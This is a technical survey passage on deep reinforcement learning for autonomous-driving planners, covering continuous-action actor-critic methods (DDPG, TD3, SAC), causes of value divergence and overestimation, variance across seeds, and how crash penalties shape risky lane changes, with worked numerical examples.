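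The rest of the training resembles that of a DQN, including the replay buffer. To explore, the planner adds random noise to each command. Lillicrap and colleagues used noise that changes gradually from step to step, because a heavy object barely responds to pushes that keep changing direction. They also replaced the occasional copying of weights with a small update at every step:

$$\theta^- \leftarrow \tau\theta + (1-\tau)\,\theta^-$$

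"Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning" sets $\tau$ = 0.001, so the target network takes about 690 steps to close half of any gap between it and the main network. The targets therefore change slowly. The paper reports that consistent training required target copies of both the actor and the critic.

DDPG was tested on more than 20 simulated tasks, almost all involving robots or simple mechanical systems. The exception was the racing simulator TORCS, where DDPG was rewarded for speed along the track and penalized for collisions. With numerical inputs, the best of five runs scored 1,840, but the average was −393. Some runs produced a planner that could complete a lap, while others produced nothing useful. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) still lists sensitivity to settings among DDPG's main weaknesses.

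Wang, Jia and Weng (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, trained a DDPG planner for TORCS with 29 inputs and separate outputs for steering, accelerator and brake. It trained for about 200 episodes and learned to ease off the accelerator before bends, which prevented skids. In races against nine computer-driven cars, it usually took the lead within one or two laps, mostly by taking bends faster. But it did not avoid the other cars, because there had been none in training.

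### TD3: two critics and a slower actor

DDPG's critic tends to overestimate, and its actor then favours the actions that the critic overrates. To reduce this, Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, made three changes. The result is twin delayed DDPG, or TD3. Two of the changes affect the target:

$$y = r + \gamma \min_{i=1,2} Q\big(s',\ \mu(s';\phi^-)+\epsilon;\ \theta_i^-\big)$$

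Two critics with different starting weights train towards the same target, which is based on the lower of their estimates. If they value the next action at 90 and 84, a reward of 0.8 gives a target of 84.0 instead of 89.9. The target may be too low, but Fujimoto and colleagues consider this less of a problem than overestimation because the actor avoids underrated actions, so the error is less likely to spread. Fujimoto and colleagues also tried a version of Double DQN, but it helped little because the actor changes so slowly that the main and target networks give nearly the same estimates.

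The second change is the small random number $\epsilon$, which makes the target depend on actions near the actor's choice as well as the choice itself. Similar commands should have similar values. If braking at 1.0 m/s² appears excellent and braking at 1.1 m/s² appears disastrous, the critic is probably wrong, and the noise smooths out such narrow peaks. Fujimoto and colleagues used a standard deviation of 0.2 and cut the noise off at ±0.5, for commands that mostly ran from −1 to 1. Scaled to an acceleration range of ±3 m/s², that standard deviation is 0.6 m/s², which is reasonable. Scaled to a steering range of ±70°, it is 14°, enough to average the value of a gentle bend with that of a sharp turn, so a planner with such a wide steering range would need less noise.

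Third, the actor and the target networks update only once for every two updates of the critics. This leaves time for the critics' errors to shrink before the actor's next update.

TD3 matched or beat the other algorithms on seven simulated control tasks, each run with ten seeds. The value of each change depended on the task. For a four-legged robot, using only one critic cut the average return from 4,185 to 850. For a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, using only one critic made almost no difference. Standard DDPG scored 3,306 on that task, a retuned version scored 8,577 and TD3 scored 9,637, so most of the improvement came from better settings. None of the tasks involved driving, so we cannot tell from these results which change matters most in a car.

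### SAC: a policy that stays varied

In soft actor-critic (SAC), the actor outputs a probability distribution over commands, and the planner draws its action from it. Haarnoja and colleagues introduced the method in *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018). It maximises the return plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out the distribution is:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\Big(r_t+\alpha\,\mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big)\right]$$

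The temperature $\alpha$ sets the weight of the entropy $\mathcal{H}$. As it approaches zero, the ordinary objective returns. The bonus enters both the critics' target and the actor's loss:

$$y = r+\gamma\Big(\min_{i=1,2}Q(s',a';\theta_i^-)-\alpha\log\pi(a'\mid s';\phi)\Big),\qquad a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s';\phi)$$

$$L(\phi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s;\phi)-\min_{i=1,2}Q(s,a;\theta_i)\Big]$$

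The actor lowers its loss by giving more probability to highly valued commands without concentrating too much on any one of them. If it could output any distribution, the best one would make each command's probability proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$. A braking rate worth 1 point less than the best one would then be about a third as likely with $\alpha$ = 1, and about 150 times less likely with $\alpha$ = 0.2. The planner therefore explores more widely on an empty road, where small changes in speed hardly matter, than close behind a lorry, where they matter a great deal. DDPG and TD3 add the same amount of noise in both cases.

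The temperature $\alpha$ is hard to set by hand because its effect depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the policy as dividing $\alpha$ by ten. The follow-up paper, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), introduces a way to adjust $\alpha$ automatically during training to keep the average entropy near a target. *Dreamer-SAC* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a target of −2 for a driving planner with two commands, steering and a combined throttle and brake. A policy that chose each command uniformly at random from a window covering 18% of its range would have the same entropy.

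*SACn* (2025) describes SAC as having five networks: an actor, two critics and a target copy of each critic. TD3 also has a target copy of its actor, which SAC doesn't need because it uses the current actor to compute the critics' training targets.

Another advantage, according to *Soft Actor-Critic*, is that such a policy can keep several near-optimal behaviours available at once. The car choosing between the gap in front and the gap behind could then give some probability to each. But most implementations use a single bell curve for each command, which can't cover both gaps without also covering the poor choice between them.

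### A Q-function with a known peak

Another approach is to restrict the shape of the Q-function so that a formula gives its maximum. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Driving Decision and Control for Automated Lane Change Behavior*, use a quadratic function of the acceleration $a$:

$$Q(s,a)=A(s)\,\big(B(s)-a\big)^2+C(s),\qquad A(s)<0$$

Three small networks compute $A$, $B$ and $C$ from the state. Because $A$ is negative, the curve peaks at $a = B(s)$, where its value is $C(s)$. If $A$ = −2, $B$ = −0.8 and $C$ = 90, the best action is to brake at 0.8 m/s², and accelerating at 0.2 m/s² would be worth 88. The training target is $r+\gamma\,C(s')$. The method needs no actor, and the action it picks always exactly maximizes its own value estimate.

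However, a quadratic Q-function can have only one peak, with equal slopes on both sides. It can't capture that braking slightly too little behind a lorry can be much worse than braking slightly too much, nor can it represent two separate good options, such as two gaps in traffic. Shi and colleagues argue that this restriction loses little because any smooth function looks quadratic close to its maximum, but the approximation can be poor further away.

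Their planner avoids part of this problem by dividing the work. An ordinary DQN decides whether to change lanes now, and that decision determines which of two quadratic Q-functions sets the acceleration. A conventional controller then steers along a smooth precomputed curve. They give one example, in which the car starts at 17 m/s, 68 metres behind a vehicle doing 35.5 m/s, and settles at a suitable speed and distance after about ten seconds. This is an easy test because the vehicle in front was pulling away. They report no collision rate and don't compare the planner with DDPG.

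### A manoeuvre with its own commands

The parametrised DQN of Zhang and colleagues, described earlier, takes its maximum over the actor's three proposals $A_k(s)$, one for each lane option $k$. Its target therefore has the same form as in a DQN:

$$y = r+\gamma\max_{k} Q\big(s',\,k,\,A_k(s')\big)$$

The actor learns by increasing the sum of the three values, $\sum_k Q(s,k,A_k(s))$, so it keeps improving even the proposals that the planner currently rejects. If a left lane change is a poor option only because the proposed speed is wrong, the actor can still learn the right speed.

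This matters when the car starts beside another car that is in its target lane and moving at the same speed. With MOBIL and the IDM, the car stays beside the other one, because neither rule changes the car's speed to reach a gap. With Zhang and colleagues' planner, the car sped up, passed the other car and moved into the gap in front of it.

They compared the parametrised DQN with MOBIL and the IDM in four scenarios on a two-lane road. The average squared acceleration, their measure of discomfort, was between 0.6 and 1.3 for the parametrised DQN and between 1.6 and 3.7 for MOBIL with the IDM. The shortest time to collision (the time until two vehicles would meet if neither changed speed) was 9 to 19 seconds for the parametrised DQN, depending on the scenario, and under 5 seconds for MOBIL with the IDM. The parametrised DQN had no collisions in 100 episodes of each scenario. But each scenario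 had one fixed set of starting positions, so the repeats added little variety, and all the listed starting speeds were 10 m/s or less.

The limits on the actions also contribute to the comfort. With sideways acceleration capped at 0.3 m/s², crossing a 3.75-metre lane takes at least seven seconds, compared with two to three for the lorry planner. Selecting an option also doesn't complete the manoeuvre it is named after. "Change left" only allows acceleration to the left, so the car has to select "change right" to stop its sideways movement at the end of a left lane change.

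### How the algorithms compare on the same roads

The 2025 CARLA study is the broadest direct comparison. It tested DDPG, TD3 and SAC, as well as PPO, TQC and CrossQ. PPO learns only from data its current policy has just gathered. TQC extends SAC by estimating a distribution of possible returns and discarding the highest values, which are the most likely to be overestimates. CrossQ is a newer method designed to learn from less data.

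All six planners received the same inputs: a compressed camera image, the next 15 points on the route, the state of the traffic lights, and the car's own speed and commands. They made 15 decisions per second. Each trained for a million steps, or about 18 hours of driving, in one small town. The researchers tested them on four routes in each of five towns, including the training town. For each algorithm, they reported the best version saved between 200,000 and a million steps. A drive counted as successful if the car ended within 5 metres of its destination.

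| Algorithm | Successful drives | Average distance from lane centre |
|---|---|---|
| TQC | 80% | 0.11 m |
| SAC | 65% | 0.16 m |
| TD3 | 60% | 0.19 m |
| CrossQ | 0% | 0.18 m |
| DDPG | 0% | 0.41 m |

PPO's results were similar to TD3's but varied more during training. DDPG drove fairly steadily on straight roads and failed at every type of junction.

SAC's lead over TD3 is one route out of 20, and TQC's lead over SAC is three. The study gives no spread across seeds, and choosing the best saved version by its results makes every algorithm look better, so the order of the top three could easily change in a repeat. The gap between TD3 and DDPG is twelve routes, which is less likely to be due to chance and agrees with what Fujimoto and colleagues found on other tasks. The CrossQ result is less informative because the study describes the algorithm in two conflicting ways, once as several actors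 and critics that check each other and once as a design without target networks. The study also left varied traffic to future work, so it mainly measured how well the planners followed roads and obeyed traffic lights.

In a different simulator, how SAC compared with PPO depended on the test. Li, Cao and colleagues trained both on a winding motorway with about 30 vehicles per kilometre, where SAC's return was about twice PPO's. On a road three times as long, SAC had fewer collisions (1.7 per kilometre against 3.7) but left the road more often (8.9 times per kilometre against 4.0). Its episodes ended after an average of only 95 metres, against 129 for PPO. Both had trained for just 40,000 steps, a twenty-fifth as many as in the CARLA study, so these figures describe early learning rather than the best either can do.

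Neither comparison included a DQN, so they do not show whether continuous commands are better than a list of discrete ones. Zhang and colleagues' test does not show this either, because their planner differed from the rules in much more than the form of its actions.

### Smoothness and its price

The clearest potential benefit of continuous commands is a smoother ride. Passengers notice jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. A planner that chooses among 21 acceleration levels between −3 and 3 m/s² ten times a second can only change its acceleration in steps of 0.3 m/s², and each step produces a jerk of 3 m/s³. A continuous planner can make smaller changes.

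Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning*, trained a DDPG planner to follow the car in front, using 1,341 recorded episodes from a busy Californian motorway. The planner chose an acceleration every tenth of a second based on its own speed, the gap and the relative speed. The car in front moved as it had in the recording. The planner's jerk stayed between −5 and 5 m/s³, while the human drivers' jerk ranged from −10 to 10. Its shortest time to collision was below 5 seconds in about 8% of episodes, compared with nearly 35% for the human drivers.

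The reward included only a very small penalty for jerk. A jerk of 5 m/s³ subtracted 0.007 points per step, while keeping the ideal distance added 0.65. Much of the smoothness may therefore come from the set-up, in which a small network received three exact numbers that changed gradually, so its output changed gradually too. The human range may also be too wide, since calculating jerk from recorded positions magnifies any measurement errors.

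A continuous range of actions allows smooth driving but does not enforce it. Zhu and colleagues' planner could have gone from full braking to full acceleration in a tenth of a second, a jerk of 60 m/s³. A planner that outputs the steering angle must learn to steer smoothly, whereas a DQN that only chooses lanes leaves the steering to a controller that engineers designed to be smooth.

One common fault is oscillation. The actor computes each command afresh, and if its output changes steeply with its input, small errors in the measured position can make it steer alternately left and right. A heavier penalty for jerk discourages this. *Highway Decision-Making and Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving via Soft Actor-Critic* (2022) presents two SAC policies for the same motorway task, trained with different weights on safety, efficiency and comfort. The CARLA study instead filtered the commands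 by blending each new one with the previous one. This works immediately but delays emergency reactions. If the previous command had a weight of 0.8, for example, the car would take about 0.7 seconds to reach 90% of full braking. Because of the filter, the study's results also do not show how smooth the actors' own commands were.

Actors can also get stuck at extreme commands. If the critic's estimated value keeps rising as braking gets harder, all the way to the limit, the actor will output full braking. Many actors keep their output between −1 and 1 with the tanh function, which flattens near both ends. At an output of 0.99, a correction has only about 2% of the effect it would have at zero, so an actor that reaches the limit because of an early critic error can take a long time to return. Lillicrap and colleagues set the initial weights so that the first commands would be close to zero.

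Exploration is also harder with continuous actions. When the lorry planner picked "change left" at random, its steering model carried out the whole manoeuvre, and the planner learned the value of a lane change. A planner that sets the steering angle 15 times a second would need about 45 suitable commands in a row to complete a three-second lane change, which random noise will rarely produce.

A planner that makes decisions more often also gives less weight to distant rewards, since the discount applies at every step. With $\gamma$ = 0.99 and one decision per second, a reward ten seconds away keeps 90% of its value. At ten decisions per second, as in Zhu and colleagues' planner, it keeps 37%. That is enough for following another car, but a planner that has to slow down now to overtake later would need a higher discount factor.

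A planner that explores too little may learn to do nothing. In one experiment, Li, Cao and colleagues trained SAC on the compressed internal state of a world model, a network that learns to predict what will happen next. Without simulated practice in that model, the car learned to stand still, which avoided every collision penalty. When it practised in the model for five steps from each recorded moment, it learned to drive, and its average return rose from −2.6 to 371.

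## Why can training fail, and what do the usual remedies achieve?

DQN, DDPG, TD3 and SAC all bootstrap, meaning they train value estimates partly on other value estimates, so an error in one can spread to others and grow with further training. In the worst case, the values grow without limit. More often, they settle at a wrong level, or two runs with the same settings produce very different planners. Target networks, twin critics and other remedies make these failures rarer but do not eliminate them.

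### The deadly triad

Value estimates can diverge when training combines bootstrapping, off-policy learning and function approximation (using a formula or network instead of a table with one entry per state). Sutton and Barto's textbook calls this combination the deadly triad. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), any two of the three are safe together. DQN and its continuous-action counterparts use all three.

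Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, explain the problem with a two-state example by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy. The first state leads to the second, the second leads back to itself, and every reward is zero, so both true values are zero. A single weight $w$ supplies both estimates: $w$ for the first state and $2w$ for the second. If training updates only the first state, each update gives

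$$w \leftarrow w+\alpha(\gamma\cdot 2w-w)=w\,\big(1+\alpha(2\gamma-1)\big)$$

With $\gamma$ = 0.99 and a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.1, each update multiplies $w$ by 1.098. After 50 updates, $w$ is about 107 times as large. If $w$ started at 1, the second state's estimated value reaches about 214, although neither state ever gives a reward.

Each update moves the first estimate towards its target, but it also moves the target twice as far in the same direction. Something similar can happen behind the lorry. An update that raises the estimated value of waiting there also raises the estimate for waiting one second later, because the network's inputs are almost the same in both scenes. The later estimate is part of the next target, so the target rises too.

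On-policy training would prevent the growth, because a car that followed the example's dynamics would spend most of its time in the second state, where each update moves $w$ towards zero. With the same settings, one such update shrinks $w$ by only 0.4%, so it takes 24 of them to cancel one update of the first state. Therefore, $w$ would still grow with a replay buffer that supplied the two states equally often.

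A target network does not stop the weight from growing in this example either. While the copy $w^-$ is frozen, $w$ can move no further than $1.98\,w^-$, but the next copy starts from there, so the weight can nearly double with every copy. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states more generally that target networks make training steadier without changing its outcome. However, *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026) proves that slow enough target updates make Q-learning converge when the estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features and certain other conditions hold. The two-state example does not meet those conditions, since $w$ grows however rarely the copy is updated.

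Training can diverge even without a deep network. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the best-known example of divergence, published by Baird in 1995, uses only a linear value function. The triad does not always lead to divergence, however. In *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*, Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025) prove that linear Q-learning stays bounded if exploration favours actions with higher estimates and adjusts its randomness suitably. Their result does not conflict with the two-state example, because that example has no actions to choose between. The proof also does not show how accurate the values are, and a bounded estimate can be badly wrong.

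### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

The maximum in the DQN target pushes values upwards even when nothing diverges. Suppose a planner has $m$ equally good actions, and its estimates have independent errors spread evenly between $-e$ and $e$. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of them is too high by an average of

$$e\,\frac{m-1}{m+1}$$

For six actions, as in the lorry planner, this is $5e/7$, so errors of up to 1 point make the maximum 0.71 points too high. In the paper that introduced Double DQN, van Hasselt and colleagues also prove a minimum overestimate that holds whatever causes the errors. If the actions are equally good and the errors sum to zero across them, with a mean square of $C$, the maximum is at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$ too high.

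Bootstrapping then enlarges the bias. If the values in the next state are already too high by $b_k$, the new target is too high by

$$b_{k+1}=\gamma\left(b_k+\tfrac{5}{7}e\right)$$

With $e$ = 1 and $\gamma$ = 0.99, the excess is 0.7 after one round and 6.8 after ten, and it approaches 71 as the rounds continue. At that limit, a planner would estimate the value of an open motorway lane at 171 when the correct value is 100.

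This is close to a worst case, because it assumes that all actions are equally good in every state and that new errors arise in every round. If one action is better than the rest by more than $2e$, it always has the highest estimate, and the bias disappears. The bias is therefore largest where the choice of action hardly matters, as in much of motorway driving.

Overestimation does damage when its size differs between states, because it can then make a worse action look better. A uniform overestimate would do no harm, since the planner only compares values. Van Hasselt and colleagues tested DQN on six Atari games, with six seeds each, and its value estimates ended well above the returns it achieved. In the two games with the most extreme overestimates, its scores fell when the overestimation began.

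Double DQN was much more accurate, but it doesn't remove the bias. Its second network is an old copy of the first, so the two tend to share errors. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, found that Double DQN still overestimated in 56 of 57 Atari games. They instead trained two Q-functions that supplied targets for each other, which reduced overestimation in 42 games and improved the score in 47. When the two Q-functions shared no layers, the values were often too low and the scores were lower than with shared layers, so reducing overestimation does not always improve the policy.

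Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, describe another source of overestimation. When an action brings a reward, the update also raises the value of the same action in the next, similar-looking state. The maximum is then more likely to select that action again, which raises its value further. This loop cannot push the value above $r/(1-\gamma)$, but that limit can be far too high. A car accelerating towards the lorry collects a reward of nearly 1 per second until it crashes, so the loop could push the value of accelerating towards 100. In the game *Alien*, Chen and colleagues found that the highest-valued next action matched the previous one more often than expected. This evidence is only suggestive, since repeating an action is often correct.

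### How often values diverge in practice

The 2018 study of the triad is the largest test of these remedies among DQN-type methods. Van Hasselt, Doron and their colleagues trained 336 variants of DQN three times on each of 57 Atari games, about 57,000 runs in total. They limited every reward to between −1 and 1 and set $\gamma$ to 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. They used the term soft divergence for estimates above that limit.

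No run produced values that grew without limit. In many runs, the values exceeded a million early in training and then fell back below 100. In the two-state example, the values also grow at first and then return to zero if there is a second adjustable weight.

Soft divergence was common, but its frequency depended heavily on how the algorithm computed its targets. It occurred in 61% of runs when the same network chose and valued the next action, and in 33% when a target network chose the action but the main network valued it. When the main network chose the action and the target network valued it, as in Double DQN, the figure was about 10%. Splitting the two roles between networks reduces overestimation, and using the frozen target network to value the action adds further stability.

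The study also varied three other parts of the algorithm:

| Target | Change | Runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning, no target network | From 1 to 10 steps before bootstrapping | 94% → 21% |
| Plain Q-learning, no target network | From a small to a larger network | 53% → 67% |
| Plain Q-learning, no target network | From uniform to strongly prioritised replay | 52% → 77% |
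| Double DQN | From uniform to strongly prioritised replay | 2% → 23% |

The first change replaces the single reward in the target with the sum of several:

$$y=r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\dots+\gamma^{n-1}r_{t+n-1}+\gamma^n\max_{a'}Q(s_{t+n},a')$$

With $n$ = 10 and one decision per second, the target contains ten seconds of rewards that the car actually received, enough to cover most overtaking manoeuvres. But an older policy chose the actions in those ten seconds, some of them at random. A good lane change can therefore get a low value because of a random mistake several seconds later.

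Prioritised replay draws transitions with large errors more often. This appeals to designers of driving planners because crashes and near misses are rare in the buffer, but it makes the training data less like what the current policy would encounter. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that a standard correction, which reduces the weight of transitions drawn too often, lowered the rate of soft divergence by up to 10 percentage points.

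Runs with impossible values usually scored worse, but some plain Q-learning runs with values around 1,000 played fairly well because their values still ranked the actions roughly correctly. The best-scoring variant overall used plain Q-learning with ten-step returns, a large network and uniform replay. The runs lasted only a tenth of the usual 200 million frames, so the study describes early learning better than final performance. It included no driving planners of the kind described here.

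### When an update brings the values closer to the truth

Repeated updates are certain to converge if each one is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two sets of values closer together by at least a fixed factor. The exact Bellman update is a contraction with factor $\gamma$. Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, asked when this still holds for a network. For small learning rates, they write the effect of one update on the whole set of Q-values as

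$$Q_{\text{new}}\approx Q+\alpha\,K D\,(\mathcal{T}^*Q-Q)$$

Here $\mathcal{T}^*Q$ is the set of Bellman targets, $D$ gives each state-action pair's share of the training data, and $K$ measures how much training on one pair changes the value of another. The three terms correspond to bootstrapping, off-policy data and function approximation, the three parts of the triad. In a table, training on one pair does not change the values of the others. In the two-state example, training on the first state changes the second state's value twice as much as the first's.

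They prove that, when $K$ stays constant, the update is a contraction if the learning rate is small enough and every pair $i$ satisfies

$$(1+\gamma)\sum_{j\ne i}|K_{ij}|\,\rho_j\le(1-\gamma)\,K_{ii}\,\rho_i$$

where $\rho_i$ is the pair's share of the data. With $\gamma$ = 0.99, the combined influence of all other pairs must be at most 1/199 of the pair's own. A useful driving network cannot meet this condition, because it has to treat a lorry 80 metres ahead much like one 79 metres ahead. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary. Breaking it removes the guarantee without making divergence certain, and Achiam and colleagues themselves call it extremely restrictive.

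Their analysis is more useful for what it implies about missing data. If the car has never changed lanes in front of a fast car, no transition directly corrects the estimated value of doing so. Training on other scenes still changes that estimate, and bootstrapping passes any error on to earlier states. A small increase in the estimate can then feed back through the training targets and grow.

To test the idea, Achiam and colleagues built an algorithm that cancels the influence that transitions in a training batch have on each other. Without a target network or a second critic, it performed about as well as TD3 and SAC on simulated robots. But it took over 50% longer to run than SAC and still diverged occasionally with a common type of network.

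### Training an actor on a faulty critic

Actor-critic methods can fail in another way. The actor can learn to output any command in its continuous range that the critic overrates, whereas a DQN can overrate only the fixed set of actions it chooses from.

Suppose the car is closing in on the lorry and should brake at 2 m/s². The critic has seen few examples of hard acceleration here, and its value estimate wrongly rises as the acceleration approaches +3 m/s². An actor that outputs +1 m/s² will then learn to accelerate harder. The critic's targets use the actor's output in the next state, so the error also spreads to earlier states. If the car accelerates and crashes, the resulting transition can correct the estimate, but it is one of hundreds of thousands in the replay buffer, so the correction may take many updates.

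Fujimoto and colleagues proved that the actor's updates produce overestimation under fairly mild assumptions, and then measured it. For two simulated walking robots, they compared DDPG's average estimate over 10,000 states with the returns its policy actually earned, and the estimates were clearly too high. They also showed how small errors add up. If $\delta_i$ is the error that training leaves in the Bellman equation at step $i$, the critic learns

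$$Q(s_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=t}^{T}\gamma^{i-t}(r_i-\delta_i)\right]$$

A leftover error of −0.1 at every step makes the value 10 points too high over a long drive with $\gamma$ = 0.99.

Another experiment in the TD3 paper trained the critic first with a fixed policy and then with an actor that was also learning. With the fixed policy, the critic's values converged even without a target network. When the actor learned at the same time, the values diverged unless the target network changed slowly. This is why TD3 updates its actor less often than its critics.

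In *MAD-TD*, Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024) trace instability to the same gap in the data: critics poorly estimate the value of actions that the current policy prefers but the replay buffer lacks. To fill this gap, they added a small amount of simulated experience from a learned world model, which made training with many updates per step more stable on control tasks.

### What twin critics leave unsolved

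Taking the lower of two estimates works well when the critics have different errors. If only one critic overestimates the value of hard acceleration, the other sets the target. With independent errors spread evenly between $-e$ and $e$, the lower estimate is on average $e/3$ too low, which partly offsets the actor's tendency to choose overrated actions.

Using the lower of two critics' values does not protect against mistakes that both critics make. Both are trained on the same buffer and the same targets, and Fujimoto and colleagues acknowledge that they are not fully independent. If the buffer contains no examples of a car accelerating hard behind a lorry, both critics may wrongly value that action at 85, so the lower value is also 85.

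Values that are too low can also do harm. *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025) found that shrinking the actor network led to underestimated values and less varied actions, and linked both to poorer training data. A planner that undervalues overtaking may rarely try it, and so have little chance to correct the estimate.

Twin critics do not prevent divergence either. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, trained SAC with two critics on a simulated walking robot 64 times, changing only the seed and making four updates per step instead of the usual one. In 31 runs, the critic's error or values exploded within 80,000 steps. The researchers had deliberately made this likely by using very wide networks without normalisation. Standard small networks stayed within bounds for 40,000 steps, even with 16 updates per step. A motorway planner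 with a few thousand weights is therefore at less risk than one with a large network trained heavily on scarce data.

Rapid early growth in a critic's values was a warning sign of failure. Bu and colleagues measured this growth up to step 15,000, when the values were still typically less than a hundredth of the level at which training failed. In pairs of runs, the one whose values grew faster failed first 78% of the time for the walking robot and 98% of the time for a four-legged robot. Engineers can therefore stop some bad runs early, but they have to set the threshold separately for each task.

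### Recent work on keeping values in range

Much recent work limits how far a network's internal numbers can grow. Layer normalisation, for example, rescales a layer's outputs to a standard range. When Bu and colleagues added it to their critic, none of 32 runs failed, compared with 17 of 32 without it, but the median return was lower. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) explains mathematically why layer normalisation, together with a penalty on large weights, stabilises learning. Its Q-learning algorithm needs neither a target network nor a large replay buffer.

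*FlashSAC* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) limits the size of the weights, the internal features and the gradients. It also makes only two updates for every 1,024 new transitions, which leaves fewer opportunities for errors to compound, and compensates with larger networks and 1,024 simulators running in parallel. Across more than 60 robot tasks, it learned faster and reached higher returns than PPO and strong off-policy methods. The advantage was largest for robots with many joints. On simpler robots, which are closer to a car with two or three commands, it only matched PPO. The tasks covered walking and handling objects, so its benefit for driving is untested.

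### Same settings, different planners

The seed fixes the network's starting weights, the random actions and the order in which transitions are sampled from the buffer. Small differences in these can grow. On the empty motorway, staying in lane is worth only 1 point more than changing, so an error of just over half a point in each estimate can reverse the choice. The car then drives differently and collects different data. According to Chen and colleagues, noise that looks harmless can change the course of training in this way even when the estimates are unbiased.

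An average can hide large differences between training runs. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), which uses a language model to invent new learning algorithms, reports returns for an ordinary DQN on the game LunarLander that ranged over three seeds from −31.6, when the lander crashed, to 180.0. DDPG's results on the racing simulator TORCS, described earlier, varied in the same way.

*Scenario-Based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Automated Driving Decision Making* (2025) trained four algorithms for a million steps on 3,300 scenarios, using ten random seeds for each algorithm. DQN and A2C, an on-policy actor-critic method, gave the most consistent results. Results varied much more for PPO and QR-DQN, a version of DQN that estimates a distribution of returns. The deadly triad requires off-policy learning, so it cannot explain the variation in PPO, which learns on-policy. Other causes, such as chance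 discoveries during early exploration, must also matter.

Consistency is also a poor indicator of quality. In *Hybrid Action Based Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Objective Compatible Autonomous Driving* (2025), which used six seeds per algorithm, a DQN that chose only manoeuvres had the lowest reward and the most collisions.

Even repeated runs can differ widely. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) compared five pairs of runs on one task, using planners trained with a limit on unsafe behaviour. Returns within a pair differed by up to 47%, and in four pairs one run had more than twice the other's safety cost at some point in training. The paper advises others to reproduce averages over seeds instead of individual runs.

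### Three meanings of "stable"

Researchers call a planner stable when its values converge, when training with different random seeds gives similar results, or when the vehicle's motion stays bounded, so that a small disturbance does not grow into a large swerve. The remedies above address convergence and sometimes consistency across seeds. Neither of these guarantees bounded motion, which passengers depend on.

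A simple calculation shows this. Suppose a car is reversing with a trailer, and the trailer's angle $x$ grows by 20% per step unless the planner applies a correction $u$:

$$x_{t+1}=1.2\,x_t+u_t$$

The penalty at each step is $x^2+10u^2$. With $\gamma$ = 0.5, the policy with the highest return is $u=-0.144x$, and the angle grows by about 5.6% per step until the trailer folds against the car. The Q-function is still finite and exact, because discounting shrinks later penalties faster than the growing angle increases them. Training could find this policy with every random seed. With $\gamma$ = 0.99, the best policy corrects more strongly, and the angle shrinks by 28% per step.

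Planners rarely use such a low discount factor, but delays are common. Imagine a simulator in which the planner can cancel the car's whole sideways offset in one step, and is rewarded for doing so. It learns exactly that, whatever the seed. In a real car whose measurements arrive one step late, the same policy gives

$$y_{t+1}=y_t-y_{t-1}$$

In that case, a car that starts 1 metre off centre weaves forever between 1 metre left and 1 metre right of centre. If the steering also responds 10% more strongly than in the simulator, the weaving grows by about 5% per step. Without the delay, the stronger steering would hardly matter.

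One SAC planner in the hybrid-action study set steering and acceleration directly. Its reward levelled off during training and its collision rate was very low, yet it often veered off the road. The study also measured how much the steering angle and acceleration varied during test drives. These measurements are closer to the third meaning than a reward curve is, but they cover only the disturbances in those drives. To establish that the motion stays bounded, engineers have to analyse the policy together with the vehicle's dynamics, delays and low-level controller.

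## Does maximising the reward produce safe driving?

Maximising the reward does not necessarily produce safe driving. A planner with an exactly correct Q-function takes the action with the highest expected return, and that action can be dangerous if the penalty for crashing is too small. Designers can raise it, but training then depends on a very rare event with a very large penalty. Constraints, risk measures and reward machines each ease part of the problem.

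### A gamble with a higher return

The reward that Hoel and colleagues gave their lorry planner can make a risky lane change worthwhile. The arithmetic below is not theirs, but it uses their numbers. The planner earns up to 1 point per second for distance driven, and loses 1 point for a lane change and 10 for a crash, which ends the episode. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99.

Suppose a car is stuck behind a lorry at 80% of its top speed, and the lorry will leave the motorway in 30 seconds. Waiting costs 0.2 points per second until then:

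$$Q(\text{stay}) = 100 - 0.2\times\frac{1-0.99^{30}}{1-0.99} \approx 94.8$$

Changing to an open lane is worth 99 if it succeeds, as in the earlier examples. With a crash probability $p$ and a crash penalty $C$, its value is

$$Q(\text{change}) = 99\,(1-p) - C\,p$$

For $C$ = 10, the two values are equal at $p$ = 3.9%. Below that, the correct Q-function gives the lane change a higher value, even though the car would crash in up to one of every 26 attempts and gain only the equivalent of six seconds' driving.

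| Crash penalty | Crash probability below which changing lanes has the higher value |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3.9% (1 in 26) |
| 100 | 2.1% (1 in 47) |
| 1,000 | 0.38% (1 in 260) |
| 10,000 | 0.042% (1 in 2,400) |

Raising the penalty from 10 to 100 only roughly halves the acceptable risk, because at a penalty of 10 most of the loss from a crash is the 99 points the car would otherwise have earned. Lowering the acceptable risk to one in a million requires a penalty of about 4.2 million.

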